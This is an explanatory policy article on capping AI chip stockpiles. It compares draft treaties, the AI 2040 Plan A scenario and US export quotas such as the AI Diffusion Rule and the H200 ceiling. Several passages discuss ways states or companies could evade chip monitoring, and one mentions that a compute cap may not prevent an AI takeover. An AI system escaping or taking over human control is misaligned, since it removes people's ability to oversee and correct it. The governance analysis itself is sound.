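# Limits on national and corporate stockpiles of AI chips

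## What a stock limit is and why the evidence is indirect

A stock limit caps the total AI computing hardware that one state or company may hold at a given time. It applies whatever the holder does with the hardware, whether training a new model, answering customers' questions or leaving it in a warehouse. No such limit is in force anywhere. The idea is part of compute governance, a field of AI policy in which governments would regulate AI through the computing hardware it runs on.

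### AI chips and the units for measuring them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Huawei sells the Ascend. All of them do a huge number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP is an amount of work and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which is a speed.

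The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the speed of sixteen H100s at 15,824 trillion FLOP per second, or 989 trillion each. An H100-equivalent expresses any other chip as a multiple of that speed, so a chip twice as fast counts as two, and different makes can be added together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, most of them TPUs.

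US export rules use another measure, total processing performance or TPP: a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The bit length is there because chips get through short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. (The match with the speed of sixteen H100s is an accident, since both sums multiply 989 by 16.)

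Developers buy these chips by the tens of thousands because both training and running a model take many of them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the company's chief science officer. Chips in a real training run reach perhaps half their peak speed. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 6,400 years to do 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 would need nearly eight months, and 100,000 would need a little over three weeks. Once trained, a model with a trillion weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), at one byte each, fills the memory of thirteen H100s, and a popular service needs many copies of the model.

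A regulator might count chips rather than models or ideas because a chip is in one place at a time and somebody had to make it. Anyone can copy a file of model weights in minutes, and a researcher can carry an algorithm across a border in their head. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares compute to enriched uranium because it is physical and can be controlled directly in a way that algorithms and data cannot. Few firms can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that ASML makes all the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. In this respect, chips may be easier to watch than nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use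 item that nuclear exporters control, compared with a single company at many steps of the chip supply chain.

All this makes new chips easy to count at the factory, but it helps much less with chips that left three years ago and have since changed hands.

### Four things a limit could cap

Writers on the subject use "compute cap" for several different rules. At least four are worth keeping apart:

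- A stock limit caps what one holder has in total, say one million H100-equivalents.
- A production limit caps how many new chips factories may make in a year.
- A facility limit caps how much computing power may stand in one place; Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities.
- A training-run limit caps the FLOP that a developer may spend on one model, which the same draft sets at 10^24.

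A holder can comply with one of these limits while defeating the purpose of another. A company that kept 160,000 H100s in 10,000 separate facilities would comply with a limit of sixteen chips per facility and still own a very large stock. A production limit does nothing at first about chips already sold, but it eventually determines the total stock: if factories may make a million chips a year and each chip lasts four years, the world ends up with four million, however many it had at the start. One reason to be stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, according to the commentary on *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, an online draft treaty text, is that chips typically last only a few years, while a factory goes on producing them. Its companion, *Article V Chip Consolidation*, would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Because that rule governs only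 where chips are, a state could comply with it while doubling its holdings.

Despite its title, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a limit on training runs rather than on chip stockpiles. The treaty would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation.

A stock limit has an advantage over a training-run limit because inspectors would not have to know what the chips are doing. The tools for checking that are immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because nobody can yet verify from outside which jobs they run. Under a stock limit, inspectors would only need to count chips, but the count would have to be nearly complete, which is hard to achieve. As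 Scher and colleagues point out in defending their own plan to track down existing chips, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and a small share of a very large stock can still be enough to train something dangerous.

### What a stock limit would be for

Nearly all the published reasoning is about broader agreements that might include a stock limit. Four purposes recur in it, and not all of them require the same limit.

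One purpose of a stock limit is to slow AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute that developers put into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and treats compute as the main driver of progress. If that is right, less hardware means slower progress. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because compute, money, talent and better methods have all grown together, so it can't show what would happen if a treaty held only one of them fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. He would gain that time through outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among companies, then among governments.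 A commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, instead preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. The commenter guessed, without giving a calculation, that in many cases these would buy 15 to 30 years by themselves.

A stock limit could also help reassure rival countries, since each would know roughly the most the other could do. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan in that scenario as essentially an arms control deal, which would let both countries take their time without fear that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead. But the limit would be hard to set. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute and that Chinese companies own just over 5%. An equal ceiling low enough to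 matter would take chips only from the Americans. A freeze at present levels would write China's disadvantage into a treaty. It would also invite the complaint that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects about its own proposal, which is that, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it unfairly divides the world into those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not.

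Many people reject balance as a goal. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure and should use it. In September 2026, President Trump also rejected a slowdown because, he said, America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

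A stock limit could also give others more warning when a party breaks an agreement, by lengthening what arms controllers call breakout time. This is how long a party would need, after deciding to cheat, to complete what the limit was meant to prevent. For a training run of fixed size, breakout time varies inversely with the number of chips available, so a run that takes three weeks on 100,000 H100s would take about 30 weeks on 10,000. This is probably the clearest argument for limiting stocks themselves, because a ban on large training runs leaves in place the hardware needed to break it. Scher and colleagues accept that a country might break out quickly under their own draft, which allows existing chips to remain. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain, but they judged that too great a sacrifice and relied on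 verification and enforcement instead. A stock limit would fall somewhere between keeping all existing chips and decommissioning them along with the supply chain.

The fourth purpose is to prevent concentration of power. The AI Futures Project fears that if companies manage to align superintelligent AI, a tiny group, or one person, will control the only such systems for some months. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists political control by the wealthy among people's reasons for wanting slower progress, alongside lost jobs and data centres' use of electricity. A ceiling for each company would bear directly on this concern, but a ceiling for each state would not, since a government could give its whole allowance to one company or keep it for itself. Not everyone who fears concentration favours limits on hardware. *AI 2040* instead proposes open research and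 dozens of companies at the frontier, and readers who discussed the scenario understood it to involve more computing power over time.

A stock limit can therefore serve one purpose without serving another. Rivals can be in balance with a million chips each or a hundred million each. Splitting one company's chips among ten owners spreads power, but it doesn't slow AI development if all ten rent their chips to the same developer.

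### Two objections

A stock limit by design applies to AI chips regardless of their use, and their civilian uses are vast. The processors that train a frontier model also run translation, drug discovery and customer service. Epoch AI notes that most of the largest owners are cloud companies that rent part of their capacity to others. Amodei argues for a slower pace of AI development, but he also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is plausible, a stock limit would risk delaying those cures even if everybody obeyed it.

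Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude that the ubiquity of AI makes arms control for military AI difficult but not impossible. They think a total ban on military use is unworkable and see more hope in banning particular applications, provided that states are clear about which ones. A stock limit is less precise about use, but it sets a number that inspectors can check. Its defenders can reduce the drawbacks of that imprecision by exempting small holdings and non-AI computers, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends for compute governance in general. These exemptions may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware heads towards twice its current level, the *AI 2040* plan would fall back on tradable permits for consumer chips, a redesign that makes them useless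 for AI training, or both.

The other objection is that capability per chip keeps rising. Part of the rise comes from better hardware, which a limit in H100-equivalents or TPP would account for but a plain count of chips would not. Software improvements are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, or 243-fold (3^5) over five years. A holder limited to one million H100-equivalents could by then do what would have taken 243 million at the start, and the limit would have to drop to about 4,100 to keep capability level. An owner of a million chips is unlikely to agree to that. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

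In a forum note, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure of 10^26 FLOP really bad news for most of the proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already.

How much this weakens the case for a stock limit depends on where better algorithms come from. Two participants in the *AI 2040* discussion disagreed on that question, and neither had proof. One held that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, in which case a cap on hardware would also slow software progress. The other thought researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest machines, and the cap would then fail outright. Some developers would rather limit capability directly. Kaplan weighs a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on pretraining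 loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. But this measure doesn't reflect the later training, and outsiders can't determine it from satellite images of a data centre.

### Where the evidence comes from

No stock limit exists yet, so nobody can say from experience how holders behave under one. Existing rules govern sales. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, adds that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers warrant extra safeguards. It does not limit what a buyer already owns or what an American company may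 hold at home. Some proposals come closer to a stock limit. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals and found that two included caps on chip production, but none capped any one holder's total.

The remaining evidence comes from related cases. Draft agreements and past export quotas show how lawyers and officials have worded similar limits. Chip specifications help with choosing a unit, and estimates of ownership help with working out what a first declaration would have to contain. Operators' failure records give some idea of how fast a stock would shrink without replacements, and detection studies give a rough estimate of how much a cheat could hide. Buyers' behaviour before earlier controls suggests what they might do between the announcement of a limit and its start. Arms treaties offer decades of practice in counting weapons and destroying the surplus, though weapons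 differ from chips in important ways. The law already has rules on when related companies count as one owner, and on what a government owes when it takes property out of use.

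## What the draft treaties and policy proposals would limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits how many AI chips may be kept together outside monitored facilities and how much computation may go into one model, but none of its fifteen articles caps how many chips a state or company may own. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal between the United States and China under which new chips would go only to licensed customers. One reader of that scenario would rather dismantle the chip industry. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable.

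| Proposal | What it limits | Where the line falls | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unmonitored clusters; computation per training run | 16 H100-equivalents; 10^24 FLOP | Owners keep them, under monitoring |
| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Sales of new chips | Licensed customers only | Governments trace them |
| A reader's alternative to Plan A | Chip production | No new cutting-edge factories | Governments destroy a large part |
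| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | 15% | Owners keep them but change their use |

A written draft is good evidence of whether rules fit together and where they leave gaps. In *Plan A*, a list of research still to do on the scenario, Larsen (2026) points out that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked it through concretely. A draft is much weaker evidence of whether states would comply. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for every article, but they add that a precedent shows only that states can agree to such a rule, and that the rule might still fail for AI.

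### The sixteen-chip line

The main unit in the draft is the covered chip cluster, which is any set of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than sixteen H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same jobs. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each in one building would equal the threshold, and a third would exceed it.

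Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every such cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility declared to a new Coalition Technical Body. It would also hand over a register with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is if the authorities could fit it with monitoring and security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared sites, and their owners would use them over a network. (That passage has no rule for the sizes in between.)

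A company buying more chips would have to give 14 days' notice of the delivery and wait for approval, but approval would be presumed for sales within and between member states.

Scher and colleagues probably did not intend the definition to cover everything that one company owns, wherever it is. The commentary refers to interconnected chips, and its examples are all equipment in one place. But the definition is loosely worded, and "any set of AI chips" could be read literally to mean all of a company's chips. Even then, the chips would only be monitored, and the owner would not have to give any up.

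The draft treaty forbids splitting large clusters to fall below the size threshold or rotating chips among sites, and a state may not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. But chips that were already in small groups when the treaty took effect could stay there, and the draft does not count an owner's small groups together.

Training time partly explains the threshold of sixteen H100s. At half of peak speed, using 8-bit numbers, sixteen H100s would need 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a developer needs approval for a training run. They would need two years to do 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the draft bans training altogether. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule quickly, but not the ban. If the threshold were 160 chips, the two years would shrink to 73 days. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so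 very few private individuals would cross the threshold, and nobody would do it by accident with old games consoles.

A lower limit is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it may become quite difficult below 100. The limit they propose is well below 100. They call the draft's numbers best guesses and would let the Technical Body lower this one, perhaps to eight.

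### What would happen to existing chips

Under the draft, most chips would keep running for permitted work, such as serving existing models. If the Technical Body could not tell whether a facility was doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they were off. This clause could apply very widely at first. Scher and colleagues expect that verification would initially require either permanent on-site inspectors or switched-off chips, because owners could probably evade today's remote monitoring. They think robust verification mechanisms built into the chips are two to five years away.

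The Technical Body could also slow chips down, restrict the traffic between them or limit the number formats they use. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow links could still answer customers' questions but could not train a large model. Such measures would limit what a holder can do with its chips without reducing the number it holds.

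The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, and it forbids owners from salvaging or reselling parts without permission. A stock limit would need a similar rule, because an owner could otherwise meet the limit by declaring chips broken and repairing them later.

Although the draft generally spares existing chips, two provisions would take hardware away from particular states. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could require a state that broke the agreement to give up AI hardware. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that period, either move its covered clusters to sites controlled by the council or make them permanently inoperable. For a departing state, this is something like a stock limit close to zero. It might not work, however. Scher and colleagues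 themselves note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

For everyone else, the closest provision to a stock limit is an optional clause that lets the council cap the yearly production of AI chips. The cap is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly while preventing anyone from stockpiling for a breakout. The clause sets no number and does not divide the output among states or companies, so one buyer could take all of it. The commentary mentions START I, a 1991 treaty that capped American and Soviet warheads, but as a precedent for the limit on training runs.

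The 120-day deadline is the same for every cluster. The commentary also outlines an alternative, staged schedule that starts with the largest sites: data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, those above 10,000 would have another 30, and smaller ones would follow. Intelligence services could then begin with what they can already find and improve their methods as they went. Scher and colleagues concede that staging might also give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. This risk would be more serious if the smallest clusters had longer than 120 days, because the owners who are hardest to find would then have the most time to disappear. If day 120 remained the final deadline, staging would only bring forward the deadlines for larger sites.

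### Plan A and the alternatives to it

The agreement in *AI 2040* begins in 2029 and delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the US and Chinese governments would gain control of the hardware. The relevant companies and factories are all in the United States, China or countries that depend on them. The two governments would tell these firms to ship chips only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. Most chips already in use are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through Nvidia's and TSMC's customer records.

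In the scenario, this search would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has tried such a search. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, as current ownership estimates imply, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 19,000 clusters of sixteen.

Licensing does not cap how many chips a customer can hold unless the licence sets a maximum. A low ceiling would also conflict with the reasoning behind Plan A. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, a co-author wrote that progress should come mostly from more hardware rather than from better algorithms. The deal is meant to be reversible. If it collapsed, each side could destroy the other's chips, but nobody could take back an algorithm. If hardware were held fixed, progress would come mainly from better algorithms, which Plan A tries to avoid.

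Plan A comes closer to a numerical cap in its fallback, a cap-and-trade scheme for consumer chips. Astral Codex Ten accepts that if production of such hardware grew enough, one actor might quietly obtain the equivalent of 5% to 10% of all the consumer hardware of 2026. Under the fallback, governments would fix the number of tradable permits for ordinary chips and leave chips that cannot train AI unlimited. This would cap the total but not any one holder's share, since a rich buyer could buy everyone else's permits. Governments would need a second rule to limit how many permits one buyer may have.

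Some readers wanted to control hardware much more tightly. The commenter who hoped to gain 15 to 30 years by restricting the supply of compute would reverse Plan A's priorities. Algorithmic research would continue, but more slowly without masses of new data centres. Another participant asked why governments could not simply dismantle the supply chain. They would destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, along with the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to build them, and would disperse the teams who know how to do the work. The participant expected rebuilding everything and training advanced AI again to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a collapsed agreement. The stock market would crash, but the participant guessed that the temporary shutdown at the start of Plan A would already cause a crash 30% to 50% as large.

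One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that any low ceiling on chips has a problem. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs might gain a great deal if everyone else had almost none, whereas it would gain little if they had vastly more. The participant guessed in response that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding such a project, and that most of its GPUs would break after about five years. Since 100,000 chips are 0.5% of a legal world stock of 20 million but 10% of a legal stock of one million, a strict stock limit needs better detection than a loose one.

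Larsen and Dean propose capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, without limiting the hardware itself. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In one worked example, the share of a company's compute used for this research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable regime in place.

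A company could meet a cap on the share of its chips used for capabilities research by expanding its total stock. If it uses 640,000 of its one million H100-equivalents for that research, it could keep using all 640,000 under a 15% cap by expanding to about 4.3 million. A stock limit would prevent this. This may be the best practical argument for combining the two limits, although Larsen and Dean's proposal would already require auditing how chips are used, which a stock limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

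### Disputes, surveillance and better algorithms

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that real agreements narrow what the parties can bargain over afterwards. It contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. The project might reply that it is only offering the United States and China a well-informed way to use brute force on each other, but the critic thinks nations would be reluctant to sign such an agreement.

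Scher and colleagues do include a procedure for disputes. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The complainant can then ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. If the council calls one, the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council must agree by consensus, so either of its two founding members, the United States and China, could veto an inspection of its own territory. For disputes between them, the draft therefore relies on each side's own intelligence services and, as a last resort, on "protective actions" that can include sabotage and military strikes. The critic's complaint applies here too, at least for these two countries, whose companies own most of the chips. The procedure would probably work better against smaller states, which have no veto. A stock limit would produce many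 routine disputes over whether a chip still works or who owns it, and would need a way to settle them without threats.

Surveillance is another common worry. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the system for tracking chips, training runs and researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Astral Codex Ten also rejects the idea that chip regulation amounts to a dystopian surveillance state. These replies are more convincing about hardware than about people, because hardly any private individual owns sixteen H100s, but the draft also provides for interviews with researchers, checks on where they work,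 and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. Those measures come from the draft's restrictions on research, and a stock limit alone would not require them.

Without limits on research, better algorithms would make the chip rules obsolete. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, as they have historically, the sixteen-chip threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year, below two after two years, and one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training much more efficient, as well as the design of better AI chips. They think this is feasible because few people can do the work, and estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers.

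One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion doubted that governments could restrict AI research effectively. They imagined an American agency with 200 staff trying to work out whether an Indian company's paper on training data contained a real advance, while European and American rivals were already copying it. They estimated that such oversight could slow progress by at most a factor of two. They had far more confidence that governments could control GPUs, factories and lithography machines, because these are physical objects. If that is right, hardware limits are easier to enforce than research limits, but governments would also have to tighten them fastest if the research limits failed.

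### How governments received the calls for a slowdown

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. A year later, the subject had at least reached the two countries' leaders. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The letter requested the technical and governance tools for pacing, not a limit on hardware. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the United States could start with domestic rules, which they argue would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from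 and less to steal.

By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The full title also includes a caution against counting them out. Trump rejected a slowdown that same month.

China has its own reasons to refuse a freeze. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. A freeze of chip stocks at present levels would be the kind of deal he expects Beijing to reject. A reader of *AI 2040* objected more specifically that the scenario treats China as a single actor. A deal might make the average Chinese citizen much richer but take away much of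 the power of Xi and the people around him, who would make the decision. Another reader replied that these leaders would do even worse if they lost the race, which is likely because they have far less compute and too little time to catch up. That gives them a reason to want some deal, though not necessarily one that preserves the gap.

Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that each country could always gain an advantage by secretly building more powerful AI than the treaty allowed, and that greater fear of AI would only lead countries to agree on a lower cap and then break that one too. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from cheating. The text of a treaty cannot settle whether countries would comply, and the AI Futures Project presents its own plan as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, rather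 than a prediction.

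## What export quotas show about capping chips by country

No government has signed any of these drafts, but the United States has already written a national chip quota into law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, capped the amount of AI computing power for each of about 120 countries. A year later it tied sales of one class of chip in China to sales in America. In November 2026 it repealed the January 2025 rule and introduced controls on data centres abroad.

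These export quotas differ from a stock limit in two ways. One state imposes them on others and leaves its own total uncapped. They also limit purchases rather than holdings, so chips a country makes for itself do not count.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three groups. Companies from the United States and eighteen partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could mostly buy chips for those places without a licence. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Every other country, from Malta to India, received the same allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 as a whole. BIS would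 normally approve licences up to that figure and refuse them afterwards, though it could raise the allocation by up to 100% for a government that gave security assurances.

| Who the limit applied to | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country with security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One buyer of small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
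| One nationally certified company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The wording resembles that of a stock limit. BIS called the allocation a "cumulative maximum installed base", and chips that broke, went missing, moved elsewhere or changed hands would stop counting towards it. But BIS planned to count sales, using the purchase orders in the applications to add up the TPP of the chips it licensed. Purchase orders don't record which chips later break, so somebody would have had to report the failures and somebody else to check them.

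Chips that a country already owned did not count against its allocation. The count began when the rule took effect in January 2025, although sellers did not have to comply until 15 May. Chips bought between those dates were supposed to use up part of the allocation, but BIS would first have had to learn of the purchases, and many of them did not yet need a licence.

A country could also hold more chips than its national allocation, because certified companies had separate limits. A company from the United States or a partner country could apply for certification to build data centres almost anywhere. Once certified, it could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the partner group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The calculation included the computing power of parent companies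 and subsidiaries.

Because these limits were shares of a company's total chips, they rose as the company acquired more. Epoch AI estimates that Google has 5 million H100-equivalents. With that many, Google could have put 350,000 in a single country, seven times that country's own allocation.

Other companies could seek certification one country at a time, and their limits rose eightfold by 2027. BIS set these limits to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several certified companies could operate in the same country, and none of their chips would count against the national allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Five certified companies could together have held 1.6 million H100s in a country with an allocation of 50,000. The rule did more to steer large holdings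 towards companies that accepted American security conditions than to limit how many chips a country had.

A buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence by certifying to the seller that it had not exceeded the limit. Because BIS would count only licensed chips, these orders would apparently not have used any of the allocation. Thirty buyers at the limit could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year.

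### Why the quotas never took effect

The Biden administration presented the rule as a way to both spread and guard American technology. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), a fact sheet, calls it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Chip companies thought the rule would do the opposite. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), called it poorly calibrated, complained that officials had written it without formally consulting industry, and warned that it could undermine American leadership.

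Allies objected too. The rule split the European Union into ten exempt countries and seventeen with quotas, as Hmaidi and Chang pointed out in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*. A cloud company serving Austrian customers might therefore put its data centre in Germany, where it would need no permit. Hmaidi and Chang judged the quotas high enough to make little difference in the short run, but found that the way Washington had imposed them upset many European governments.

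In May 2025, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements due to start on the 15th and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Hmaidi and Chang had expected President Trump to keep the rule because it suited his "America first" approach. The quotas stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but nobody enforced them, so they provide no evidence about whether buyers would have complied, how many would have split their orders, or whether BIS could have kept an accurate count.

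### The ceiling on H200 sales to China

The Trump administration's own quantity limit applied to China. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would consider applications to sell some chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of normally refusing them. The chips had to be below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The best-known chip in this class is Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory.

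To stay under the ceiling, an exporter had to show that the total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau would be no more than 50% of the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. It also had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and to have an independent American laboratory test a sample of each shipment.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under this rule. CNAS started from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. It inferred from the H200's launch date that 2 million of these were H200s, assumed that 85% of those (1.7 million) had gone to American customers, and halved the result. Adding a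 comparable AMD chip brings the total to about 890,000. If the government approved every type of chip that qualifies, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents.

Neither of the main assumptions comes from sales records. The 85% is based on where AI supercomputers of all kinds outside China were located in early 2025, and H200 buyers may have been distributed differently. If Nvidia had sold only 1.5 million H200s, 75% of them to Americans, the ceiling would be about 560,000.

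Even the lower figure, a ceiling of 850,000 H200s for China, would be seventeen times what BIS had allotted Austria a year earlier and more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. CNAS also regarded the ceiling as a statement of current policy rather than a firm constraint, since the administration could approve sales above it at any time.

Actual sales were far lower. Kuai Keji's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet in August, relayed reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had approved up to 100,000 per company but was releasing only small batches. Nvidia said the chip's sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $890 million. In the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there and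 then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue worldwide for that quarter.

At roughly $31,000 a chip, the price that Scher and colleagues' figures imply for an H100 in 2025, the two quarters' sales come to about 100,000 chips at most. That is around an eighth of CNAS's ceiling, so the 50% rule probably never limited sales. Washington's slow licensing held them back, and Beijing may have too. CNAS describes reports that Chinese customs had told agents not to let H200s in and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. Because sales stayed so far below the quota, this case can't show how a country behaves when a quota does restrict what it can buy.

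### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with rented computing power. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can still use them over a network if someone else installs them abroad, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This is broader than the rule CyberScoop described, which restricted only data centres in the embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face export restrictions later. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

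Separately, sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

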